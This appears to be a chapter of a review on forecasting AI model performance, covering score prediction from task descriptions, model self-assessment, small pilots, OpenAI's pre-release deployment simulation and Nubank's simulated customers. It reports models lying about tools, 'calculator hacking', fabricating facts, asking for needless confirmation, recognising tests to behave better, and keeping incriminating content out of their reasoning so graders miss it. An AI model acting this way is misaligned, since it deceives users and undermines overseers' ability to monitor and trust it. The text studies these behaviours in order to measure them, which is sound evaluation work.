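Other systems' results on a task, when they exist, are also difficult to improve on as a predictor. On SWE-bench Verified, a task's average success rate among other agents predicted new agents' results with an AUROC of 0.852, without any estimate of the new agents' ability. The predictor for new tasks, which used 15 ratings per task and each agent's ability, reached 0.840. The comparison is rough because the two tests withheld different results, but it suggests that an evaluator should look for other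 systems' results on a task before paying for ratings.

An evaluator can keep the scale fixed by estimating item difficulties from one set of models, then holding them constant and estimating only the abilities of new models. Epoch does something similar with benchmarks in its indexes for single fields. Fixed difficulties keep the forecasts for older models from changing, but they can become wrong for newer models. In the calculator example, difficulties estimated from the older models would give a newer model that gets 80% on trivia a 20% chance on the multiplication, when its real chance is 80%.

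## Forecasting a score before running the test

ADeLe's assessor learns from a system's results on thousands of items, and predicted item difficulties come from the results of other AI systems. Someone planning a new benchmark, or a company with an unusual kind of work, may have neither set of results, and only a written description of the task or enough money to try a system on a handful of cases.

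### A score from a written description

Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, tested how well language models can forecast a benchmark score from a description alone. They collected 2,290 GPT-4 and GPT-4o scores from published papers. For each score, GPT-5-mini read the paper that reported it and the paper that introduced the dataset (sometimes the same paper). It then wrote a structured description of the task, the source of the data, the scoring rule, the prompt, and anything likely to make the task hard, such as long texts. The description left out the dataset's name and all numerical results.

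A second language model, the forecaster, read this description and the name of the model being tested, but none of the questions. It wrote a short rationale and then forecast a score from 0 to 100. The table gives the average error in points.

| Forecaster | Scores from 2023–2024 | Scores from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all the scores, for every test | 21.4 | 23.0 |
| Average of the most similar descriptions | 19.9 | 21.2 |
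| Qwen3-32B | 19.6 | 19.6 |
| GPT-5 | 14.7 | 14.8 |

GPT-5's error was about a third smaller than the constant forecast's, but it was still 15 points. With an error that large, a forecast of 70% can't reliably distinguish a test the model has nearly mastered from one it fails almost half the time. People also found this hard. Seven doctoral students made 140 forecasts from the same kind of description and missed by 19.6 points on average, compared with 21.7 for a constant forecast.

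GPT-5 was better at forecasting which of two tests would be harder. When two parts of a dataset differed only in content, and the model, prompt and scoring rule were the same, it ranked them correctly much more often than chance. For example, it forecast that GPT-4o would solve 68% of the puzzles that callers to a radio show answer live and 14% of those that listeners get a week to solve. The actual figures were 65% and 6%. A benchmark designer could have learned from this forecast that the live puzzles would soon be too easy.

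Park and colleagues examined the 100 largest errors in forecasts of accuracy. In about a third, the forecaster predicted a score too close to that of random guessing. In another third, it underestimated how mistakes accumulate over several steps, as in the earlier example of ten additions that must all be right.

### Keeping published results out

GPT-5 might have read some of these papers during training and remembered the scores, but two checks suggest this explains little of its success. Its error was about the same for scores published in 2025, after its knowledge cutoff. Many of those scores were on older datasets, but its error was only slightly higher on new ones, at 15.1 points. Human reviewers also checked 60 descriptions and found no leaked scores and only one description that failed the anonymity check.

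Searching the literature can also leak the scores being forecast. When the researchers gave GPT-5 ordinary web search, it could identify about 70% of the source papers. They replaced this with a tool that searches a preprint server and blocks each record's own source papers. With up to four searches, GPT-5's error on the 2023–2024 scores fell from 14.7 to 14.0 points, while Qwen3-32B's rose from 19.6 to 20.8. Even GPT-5's small gain may overstate the benefit of searching, since a later paper could repeat a score from a blocked one.

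The most convincing check used 79 scores from 52 new papers. GPT-5 made its forecasts before outside search engines had indexed the papers, and the researchers discarded any forecast where it had still found the target paper. GPT-5's average error was 15.0 points without search and 14.1 with it, compared with 25.5 for the constant forecast.

The descriptions may still be better than a planner's, because they come from finished papers. A planner often hasn't settled the prompt or scoring rule yet. The experiment also covers only two target models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

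### Adding scores from other tests

Forecasts improve much more when some related scores are available. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, gave GPT-5.5 the scores of five similar models on a benchmark and asked it to forecast the score of a sixth. Its median error was 3.5 points with the names of the models and the benchmark, and 4.7 without them. The difference may come from useful knowledge about the models or from remembered leaderboard results. This experiment uses a 2026 model but doesn't repeat the one by Park and colleagues, whose forecaster received no scores.

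Zeng and Papailiopoulos also built a cheaper predictor, BenchPress, from a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks in which only 23% of the scores were known. It converts percentage scores to logits, puts the benchmarks on a common scale and forecasts the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

$$\hat x_{mb} = \mu + a_m + c_b + u_m \cdot v_b$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_m$ and $c_b$ are adjustments for the model and the benchmark, and $u_m$ and $v_b$ are lists of two numbers each that capture how well particular models do on particular kinds of test. The formula's median error was 4.6 points, about the same as GPT-5.5's without names.

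BenchPress can also forecast scores for a new model after a few tests. In a trial on 27 models, it used only results from older models and a random selection of the new model's own scores. The typical error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. These figures exaggerate the later gains, because the calculation counts each known score as a forecast with no error. For a model with 21 scores, knowing ten would make almost half of the counted forecasts perfect.

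### Asking the model whether it will do well

One way to forecast a model's score is to ask the model itself. Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, tried this on a problem that companies and hospitals often have. A model reads one person's record and estimates the probability of an outcome, such as diabetes, without having seen any examples with known outcomes. The researchers wanted to predict how well these estimates, called risk scores, would separate people with the outcome from people without it. They measured this by AUROC, applied here to the risk scores. Across 31 datasets, GPT-4o's AUROC ranged from 0.49, no better than guessing, to almost 1.

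The researchers described the task to each model and asked it to predict its AUROC or rate its own skill before it saw any records. GPT-4o's answers had some relation to its results, but those of the three smaller models (GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) had little or none.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, found little sign that newer models judge their own abilities well. They asked GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and six smaller models to forecast their own accuracy in different MMLU subjects, then compared the forecasts with the results on 23 subjects.

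| Basis for the forecast | Correlation with actual accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model's own forecast, from a description | 0.06 |
| Model's own forecast, after seeing the questions | 0.43 |
| Same, but asked about AI agents in general | 0.40 |
| Other models' forecasts about themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.62 |
| Other models' actual accuracy | 0.83 |

Models forecast their scores more accurately when they saw the questions, but asking about "you" was hardly better than asking about AI agents in general. Other models' results were by far the best guide. MMLU subjects are a weak test of self-knowledge because mostly the same subjects are hard for different models. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation is specific to a model. Across four kinds of test, the largest models' forecasts from descriptions were not detectably more accurate, though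 a small improvement is still possible.

Models also tend to overestimate their chances of success. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found this in every model they tested for *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, although most of the models could tell their likely successes from their likely failures better than chance. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chance of completing command-line tasks before they started. On one benchmark, the average forecast was 13 percentage points too high for GLM-5.2 and 38 points too high for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. On a harder benchmark, the forecasts were 15 and 41 points too high.

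The gap was nearly the same on both benchmarks, so a company could probably measure a model's overconfidence on one set of tasks and subtract most of it from forecasts for similar tasks. That would improve the average forecast but wouldn't help identify which tasks the model will fail.

### Signals from cases without answers

A model's outputs contain more information about how well it will perform than its self-assessment does, even when the right answers are unknown. Ren and colleagues ran each model on up to 1,000 records per dataset and looked for signs of success that didn't require the real outcomes.

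The best predictor of AUROC for all four models was the standard deviation of the model's risk scores. A model that can't tell people apart often gives everyone nearly the same probability. This spread accounted for 60% of the variation in AUROC between datasets for GPT-4o and 27% for Llama-3.1-8B. With only 31 datasets, the second figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 55%.

The researchers then created 285 more tasks by having the models predict other columns of the same data. GPT-4o-mini's average AUROC was 0.72 overall, but 0.84 on tasks where the standard deviation of its predicted probabilities was at least 0.4. The maximum possible is 0.5, when half the probabilities are 0 and half are 1. There were clear exceptions, since a model can also be confidently wrong.

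A model's average confidence in its individual predictions was a good indicator of performance for GPT-4o but a much weaker one for the other three models. Masking, which uses a dataset's extra columns as a practice test, worked poorly for all four. A hospital using this method might hide each patient's blood pressure, have the model guess it from the rest of the record, and take good guesses as a sign that the model will also predict diabetes well. For GPT-4o-mini, 81% of the variation in AUROC was between columns of the same dataset and only 19% was between datasets, so success on one column was a poor guide to success on another.

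This is partly because some columns are harder to predict by any method. When Ren and colleagues divided each AUROC by that of a conventional model trained on known outcomes, the share of variation between datasets rose to 53%. GPT-4o-mini did do better on some subjects than others, but a hospital would need known outcomes to identify them this way.

### Grading long answers from sixteen examples

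Some tasks can't be graded as simply right or wrong. A summary, for example, can be accurate but hard to read, and checking it takes an expert's time. In *Instance-level Performance Prediction for Long-form Generation Tasks*, Hsu, Braylan and colleagues (2025) forecast the quality scores of long outputs such as summaries, translations and computer code.

One method forecasts the grade of an answer that a model has already written. Llama 3.2 11B wrote three answers to each question, and a program measured how closely they agreed. A random forest learned from graded examples how agreement relates to quality, then predicted a score, mostly on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval. All three answers to a question get the same agreement measure, so the method can flag a doubtful question but can't pick the best answer.

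The typical error (the root mean square, which gives large misses extra weight) was 0.17 with either four or 16 graded examples, and fell to 0.14 with the full training data. Asking Llama to grade its own answers after seeing 16 graded examples was less accurate, with an error of 0.22.

The errors behind these averages differed widely. The error was 0.36 for whether a function call was correct and only 0.02 for the fluency of summaries. But the fluency scores hardly varied, so a constant forecast would also have come close.

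The intervals were mostly too narrow. Even with the full training data, the best method's 95% intervals contained the true score only about 79% of the time. When the forecast used Llama's stated confidence instead of agreement between answers, the intervals contained the true score at most 16% of the time. A user who relied on the lower end of such an interval would often accept bad answers.

The three approaches answer different questions, so their errors aren't directly comparable:

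| Study | What the forecaster needs | What it returns | How wrong it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | A description, with no trials | One score for a whole test | About 15 points on average with GPT-5 |
| Ren and colleagues | Model outputs for many cases, with no answers | A sign of which tasks will go well | Spread leaves 40% of the variation unexplained for GPT-4o, 73% for Llama |
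| Hsu and colleagues | Three outputs per question and 16 graded examples | A quality score and an interval for each output | 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, with intervals mostly too narrow |

All of these figures come from models released by 2025. The finding that models are poor at predicting their own success from a description has the clearest support from 2026 models, although the newer studies used different tasks.

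### What sixteen trials can tell

A user who can check right and wrong answers has a simpler option, which is to run a small pilot. Suppose the law firm from the earlier example picks 16 leases at random, and the model handles 12 of them correctly. The observed success rate, $\hat p$, is 75%. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible true rates:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

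With $n = 16$ trials and $z = 1.96$, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 51% to 90%. The firm can be fairly sure that the model succeeds on more than 40% of its leases, but can't tell whether the true rate is 60% or 85%. If the firm tested 64 leases and the model handled 48 correctly, the interval would narrow to 63%–84%.

The Wilson interval also works when every trial succeeds. For 16 successes in 16 trials, it runs from 81% to 100%. The simplest textbook interval would have no width, which would wrongly imply that the model never fails.

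The calculation assumes that the trials resemble the firm's future work and are independent, so repeated runs on a few leases can't replace trials on new leases.

Even a very small pilot compares well with a forecast made from a description. If the true success rate is 75%, an estimate from six trials will be off by about 15 points on average, which is roughly GPT-5's average error in the experiment by Park and colleagues. An estimate from sixteen trials will be off by about 8 points.

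The firm could also combine a forecast from a description with the pilot results, as in the earlier example of partial pooling, by counting the forecast as six extra trials. If the forecast was 60% and the pilot produced 12 successes in 16, the combined estimate would be $(0.6 \times 6 + 12)/22$, or 71%. The weight of six is only a starting point, because it comes from forecast errors on published benchmarks, and a forecast for the firm's own leases could be more or less accurate.

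## Replaying real conversations to forecast behaviour after release

A pilot of sixteen cases can show roughly how often a model does a task correctly, but it is too small to measure the rate of failures that occur about once in 1,000 replies. A developer releasing a new chat model needs to know about such failures, because there will be many of them across all its users. If the developer already has an older model in use, it also has records of what users ask.

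In deployment simulation, the unreleased model answers recorded messages that real users sent to an older model, and the developer measures how often the new model misbehaves. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* and test it on models from OpenAI, where they work. They forecast rates of misbehaviour, such as lying about a tool, and their graders don't check whether the model solved the user's problem.

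### From recorded conversations to a forecast

To forecast how GPT-5.4 would behave from conversations with GPT-5.2, the researchers work through five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with GPT-5.2. Keep each conversation up to that message, and delete everything after it.
2. Have GPT-5.4 write the next reply, using software that resembles the real product as closely as possible.
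3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list and fix the instructions that a grading model will follow for each. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After the release, run the same graders on GPT-5.4's real conversations and compare the rates.

Williams and colleagues write $r_c(X \to Y)$ for the rate of misbehaviour $c$ when model $X$ answers conversations recorded with model $Y$. Their forecast for GPT-5.4 is $r_c(5.4 \to 5.2)$, which they compare with $r_c(5.4)$, its rate in real use.

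Freezing the graders in step 4 stops the developer from changing what counts as misbehaviour after seeing the results, but the graders can still be wrong. A grader that misses half of all lies will miss about half both before and after release, so the forecast will look accurate even though the true rate is twice the forecast. Graders can also flag harmless replies. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI traced one bad result on a safety test to requests to translate text containing disallowed content. Its policies allow such translations.

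The replay covers only one reply per conversation. In real use, a person would react to that reply, and the new model would also have written the earlier replies. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in the forecasts.

### Forecasts for three launches

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. The researchers removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts, API use, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts may not hold for those uses.

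The study tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate, help with violent crime, or replies that reinforce a user's delusions. Most of the others are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts or claiming to work in the background. A GPT-5 grader labelled the last reply in each conversation. Four successive models gave three launches to forecast, and therefore 60 pairs of forecast and actual rates.

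The simplest forecast is whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared their method with the tests that OpenAI already used for its launch decisions. These tests use real prompts on which earlier models had failed, and they cover nine of the harmful-content categories. OpenAI warns that error rates on these prompts don't represent average traffic, but a change in the rates could still show whether misbehaviour will rise or fall in real use.

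When a rate changed at least 1.5-fold after a launch, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time in those nine categories, compared with 54% for the selected prompts. Across all 20 categories, the simulation was right for 84% of such changes.

The simulation's 92% and the selected prompts' 54% are 12 and 7 correct forecasts out of only 13 cases, pooled over three launches. Three of the five cases where the methods differed were changes in extremist content. In those three, the selected prompts produced no failures with either the old or the new model, which the researchers counted as a wrong forecast. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the selected prompts in 7. When changes of any size count, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the selected prompts in 16.

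A developer also can't know before launch which changes will be large, so it is more useful to know how far to trust a forecast of a large change. Based on the rounded rates for the same nine categories, 12 of the simulation's forecasts were for a change of at least 1.5-fold. The direction was right in 10 of those cases, and in 7 the actual rate changed by at least 1.5-fold in that direction. A forecast of a large change was therefore a good reason to look more closely, although some of those changes didn't happen.

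Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across all 60 pairs. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold, which is equivalent to forecasting either 15 or about 7 cases per 100,000 replies when the actual figure is 10.

The correlation overstates how much the simulation adds, because some misbehaviours are always far more common than others. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 both concealed uncertainty about 245 times per 100,000 replies, but helped with self-harm only about four or five times. Anyone who knew GPT-5.2's rates could therefore predict most of this pattern for GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a log-scale correlation of about 0.88 between the simulation's forecasts and the actual rates. Using GPT-5.2's rates unchanged as the forecast gives 0.87, and both forecasts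 have a median error of about 1.5-fold.

### No better overall than assuming no change

Williams and colleagues made that comparison their main test. They hypothesised that the simulation would forecast GPT-5.4's rates better than the assumption that nothing would change from GPT-5.2, and the data did not support this. Here are some of the successes and failures, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
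|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Concealed uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about tools three times as often as GPT-5.2, and it did. A forecast based on the old rate could not have predicted this increase. The simulation also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, but they became more common.

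The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. That forecast was 21 times too low. Williams and colleagues say that errors this large limit how much anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

For the overall comparison they used a score based on how surprising the actual counts would be under each forecast. If the actual rate is $q$ and the forecast is $p$, and both are small, the forecast's penalty per reply, compared with a perfect forecast, is approximately

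$$q\ln\frac{q}{p} - (q - p)$$

The penalty grows with the actual rate, so common misbehaviours count for more. The forecast for fabricated facts was only 2.5 times too low, but its penalty was about 1.4 times as large as the one for calculator hacking.

The simulation had the smaller penalty in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average penalty was slightly larger. To judge whether chance could explain the result, the researchers tried every combination of reversed signs for the 20 category differences, about a million in total. The simulation did at least as well as its actual result in 66% of them ($p = 0.66$). The average also depends heavily on a few categories. The simulation would have come out ahead if the fabricated facts category were excluded, and much further behind if lying about tools were excluded.

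The simulation beat the old rates more often in categories that changed more. Its forecasts were off by a smaller factor in 8 of the 11 categories that changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the other 9. This is partly because a forecast of no change is, by definition, off by at least 1.5-fold in those 11 categories.

The simulation did better than rates estimated from the selected prompts in 6 of 9 categories, with a $p$-value of 0.047. Those estimates were a weak baseline because the researchers fitted a line for each category to the results of only three earlier models. GPT-5.4 never failed the selected prompts about non-violent crime, so the line gave a rate of 0.7 per 100,000, but the actual rate was 11.4.

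OpenAI was testing its own method on its own data, so it matters when the researchers registered their forecasts. They registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but, by their account, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they corrected two errors in the forecasts they were comparing theirs with.

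| Forecasts | $p$, against old rates | $p$, against selected prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The only forecasts made entirely before the release therefore didn't clearly beat either alternative. One of the corrected errors was the old rate for fabricated facts, which someone had entered as 74 instead of 267.7, making the assumption of no change look much worse than it was. Williams and colleagues report all of this and add that the final result against the selected prompts should not count as confirmation. Their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are even weaker evidence because they were retrospective.

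### Where the errors came from

A forecast can miss because the test software differs from the real product, or because people talk to the new model about different things. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations, once they had them. The full error is the product of two ratios:

$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}$$

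In the first ratio on the right, the model and conversations are the same, so a difference must come from the test environment or chance. In the second, only the conversations differ.

The two errors can cancel. If the environment halves the rate of a misbehaviour and the old conversations double it, the forecast will be exactly right by luck.

The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was the software they used to generate replies, which differed from ChatGPT's. They have since changed their software. If they are right, forecasts for later models should be noticeably better, and OpenAI could show this by publishing the same comparison for those models.

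Changes in the conversations were a smaller problem in this study, but the four models were released within months of each other and could do similar things. A model with a new ability may attract requests that don't appear in the recorded conversations. Even between releases, misbehaviour rates drifted from week to week, often by more than they changed from one model to the next. Some of this drift may have come from OpenAI's updates to the models' instructions rather than from users. The researchers sampled conversations from a long period but now think the most recent ones would have been a better choice.

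### When a model can tell that it is being tested

A model may also behave better in an ordinary safety test than it would with a real user because it recognises the test. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and replayed conversations may avoid it. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of tests of model behaviour.

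Williams and colleagues used three methods to measure whether GPT-5.2 could tell tests from real use. In the simplest, a separate copy of the model read a finished conversation and judged whether it came from real use or a test. It labelled at least 98.9% of runs from every group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. The traditional tests included AIME questions, SWE-bench problems and situations designed to tempt a model into scheming. They often contained obvious cues, such as exam-style wording or a request for a file called `solution.py`. The real conversations it mistook for tests mostly came from people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

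A detector asked to look for tests may pick up on details that the model ignored while working, so the other two measures use the model's own written reasoning. In alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs, depending on the kind of test, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. It reasoned about how someone might grade or monitor it, which the researchers call metagaming, in 62% to 76% of alignment runs and 0.12% of real conversations. On all three measures, the simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones.

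Knowing that it is being tested helps a model less on an AIME question, which it still has to solve, than on a test of honesty, which it may pass just by behaving well until the test is over. GPT-5.2's thoughts about being tested also seemed to influence its decisions more often in the alignment tests than in the simulated conversations.

The similarity to real traffic is good evidence that replayed chats look natural to GPT-5.2. Their forecasts can still be inaccurate, since the same kind of simulation badly underestimated calculator hacking. A simulation can also arouse too little suspicion. One commenter on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that models often suspect a test when a tool fails or a file changes unexpectedly, and that this may happen less in simulations than in real use.

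### Simulating the tools

Replaying a chat is fairly simple, but replaying a coding agent's session is harder because the agent may call tools hundreds of times, and each result depends on the state of files, websites and other services at that moment. The developer can't easily recreate that state. It also can't run an unreleased model on live systems, because the model might delete data or leak secrets, which are the kinds of harm the test is meant to predict.

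Williams and colleagues had another language model invent the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 recorded tasks that OpenAI's own staff had given to the coding agent Codex, all with a complete copy of the code from that time. GPT-5.4 had done the original work, GPT-5.5 redid the last turn, and GPT-5.4 played the tools. To make its responses realistic, the researchers gave it:

- the original conversation, so that a repeated command could return the same result or the same failure
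- the code as it was at the time, in a closed environment where it could run commands
- a searchable collection of real tool calls and responses from other conversations
- read-only access to some network services

They then showed a judge, also based on GPT-5.4, a real and a simulated version of the same turn and asked which was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them. A judge that couldn't tell the difference would choose it 50% of the time.

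The tool responses can therefore look right to a language model, but a person or a stronger model might still notice differences. The researchers had also refined the simulator over eight rounds against this kind of judge. As a more direct check, they had GPT-5.4 redo its own tasks, and its rates of misbehaviour were close to those in the real recordings. For GPT-5.5, the simulation predicted more misbehaviour in most categories than GPT-5.4 had shown.

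OpenAI has kept using the method, and its GPT-5.6 system card has forecasts for both ChatGPT and internal use. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI simulated Astra on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. Astra received about 53% fewer flags than GPT-5.6 Sol for more serious misbehaviour on the same tasks. OpenAI cautions that its staff use Codex differently from its customers, so the result doesn't directly measure how safe Astra is outside the company.

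Another reason for caution about the 53% is that the graders judged misbehaviour by reading the model's reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. Some of the drop could therefore be due to graders missing misbehaviour rather than Astra misbehaving less. Repeating the count using only the agent's actions would help to separate the two explanations.

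### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators offered people free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish their conversations.

The researchers had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 of these conversations. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. They were right about which of two models would misbehave less in 64% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. That is a modest result, but the conversations were two to three years old.

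Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the comparison to five OpenAI models and looked at where the forecasts fail. Replaying WildChat conversations with GPT-5.1 produced calculator hacking at a rate similar to that in real use, even though the old conversations could not have contained it. But for six kinds of misbehaviour linked to tools and longer tasks, the average error was about 37 times as large as for the rest. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting, so they offered few opportunities to misuse a tool.

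Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. When Williams and colleagues hid it from the grader, the average error for dishonesty and similar behaviour rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that could be due to chance. The increase was much larger for concealed uncertainty, where Sheahan and Carroll found that the error roughly tripled. A grader that can't see the reasoning can't easily tell when a confident answer hides doubts.

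Researchers can also use public conversations to compare models from rival companies. Sheahan and Carroll collected replies from 15 models, made by four developers, to 10,000 WildChat prompts and used GPT-5.4 to flag replies as misaligned. For 11 of the models, they could compare the resulting ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates conversations designed to provoke serious misconduct. The two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order.

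Agreement between two tests is weaker evidence than agreement with real use, and nobody checked the other companies' models against those companies' private records. Newer models tended to do better on both tests, so a wide range of release dates may account for much of the agreement, as with Epoch's correlations between benchmarks. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect everyday faults such as invented facts. They also admit an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. Replacing the judge with o3 hardly changed the order of the models, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

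### Failures too rare to appear

In OpenAI's experiments, the method couldn't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Even at that rate, a sample of 200,000 replies has a 37% chance of containing no cases. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays, and a single case would be weak evidence of how common it is.

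New kinds of misbehaviour are harder to find than known ones, because someone has to notice them first. Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 and found no new kind. They conclude that any new kind occurs at most about three times per 100,000 replies. At that rate, the sample should contain about 20 cases, and the chance of fewer than ten is about half a percent. The conclusion depends on the assumptions that the search always finds a misbehaviour with at least ten cases and that there are at most ten new kinds.

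The evidence for the first assumption is limited. Calculator hacking was the only new misbehaviour the researchers knew of in ChatGPT over the period. The automated search would have found it in a simulation of GPT-5.1 before release, but GPT-5.1 did it fairly often, so this case doesn't show how well the search finds rare behaviours.

Sampling more heavily from risky conversations would help to measure rare failures. Suppose one in 1,000 conversations is about a certain kind of medicine, and a failure occurs in one in 10,000 of those and nowhere else. A million random replays would include only about 1,000 conversations about the medicine, and probably no failures. A million replays of conversations about the medicine would produce about 100 failures, and dividing their failure rate by 1,000 would give the rate across all conversations. Williams and colleagues propose this kind of sampling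 for future versions. It works only if the developer can guess which conversations are risky and such conversations already exist.

Some failures also take time to develop. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed in new ways during limited use inside the company. Existing pre-release tests had missed these failures. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from what it had seen. Replaying a single reply, or the last turn of a task, is unlikely to reveal a mistake that takes hours to develop.

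### Simulated customers at Nubank

Nubank, a digital bank, uses simulation to measure something closer to task success. Its AI agents help customers in Brazil with problems such as a card that hasn't arrived. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bank tests new versions before releasing them. Instead of replaying recorded chats, it uses a program called Snowglobe to simulate customers, each with a problem and a way of writing, who respond to what the agent says. Snowglobe also generates the results when the agent looks up a delivery or orders a new card. The conversation can therefore change with the new agent's replies, which replaying a single reply doesn't allow, but its realism depends on how well Snowglobe imitates customers.

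The researchers first checked the simulator on four versions of the card delivery agent that had already served real customers. For each version, a language model graded 1,000 real and 250 simulated conversations on five points, including whether the agent failed to reissue a card and whether its answers were concise. The table gives the average failure rate. The simpler simulator is a language model that plays the customer without Snowglobe's planning.

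| Version | Real customers | Snowglobe | Simpler simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.8% | 33.1% | 45.3% |
| 2 | 43.7% | 55.6% | 43.2% |
| 3 | 36.3% | 33.8% | 37.9% |
| 4 | 29.7% | 30.3% | 45.7% |

Snowglobe identified the best and worst of the four versions and put five of the six pairs in the right order. The correlation with the real failure rates was 0.74. Alcobaça and colleagues call this high, but with only four versions it is weak evidence, since a random order would get at least five pairs right one time in six. Snowglobe and the simpler simulator both missed the real rates by about 5.7 points on average, though the simpler one ranked the best version last.

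The simulated customers wrote a median of 111 words per conversation, compared with 19 for real customers, and sent six messages instead of three. Seven experts read 100 conversations without being told which were real, and identified 77 correctly. An agent that handles long explanations well could perform better in this simulation than with people who type a few words on a phone.

The bank then used the simulator to improve a new agent that handles a wider range of card problems. It tested five versions and chose the one with the fewest unnecessary transfers to human staff, at 16.0% compared with 22.4% for the starting version. In a live test against the old card delivery agent, the share of customers who resolved their problem without asking for a human was 4.9 percentage points higher with the new agent. The bank's satisfaction score, which is the percentage of customers who would recommend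 the service minus the percentage of critics, rose by 37 points.

These are large improvements, but they don't test the simulator's forecast. The simulation compared versions of the new agent with each other, while the live test compared the chosen version with the old agent, which could do less. The starting version might also have beaten the old agent by a wide margin.

A later experiment came closer. Nubank ran more than 16,000 simulated conversations with 29 setups, looking for an openly available model to replace GPT-5.2 in the new agent. It picked Qwen3.5-122B, which left fewer conversations incomplete than GPT-5.2 (22.6% against 37.6%) but failed far more often to look up information it needed (35.2% against 2.4%). The team improved the model's prompt to reduce these lookup failures, then tried the model on customers. The share who resolved their problem without asking for a human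 rose by 8.8 points, with no clear change in satisfaction.

The live result fits the simulated gain in completed conversations, although the prompt had changed in between. It doesn't show how often the simulator rejects setups that customers would have preferred, because Nubank only ran live tests on setups that had passed the simulation. Nubank could find such mistakes by trying a few rejected setups on a small number of customers, but those customers would get an agent that the bank expects to be worse.

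## Comparing test scores with expert review and field trials

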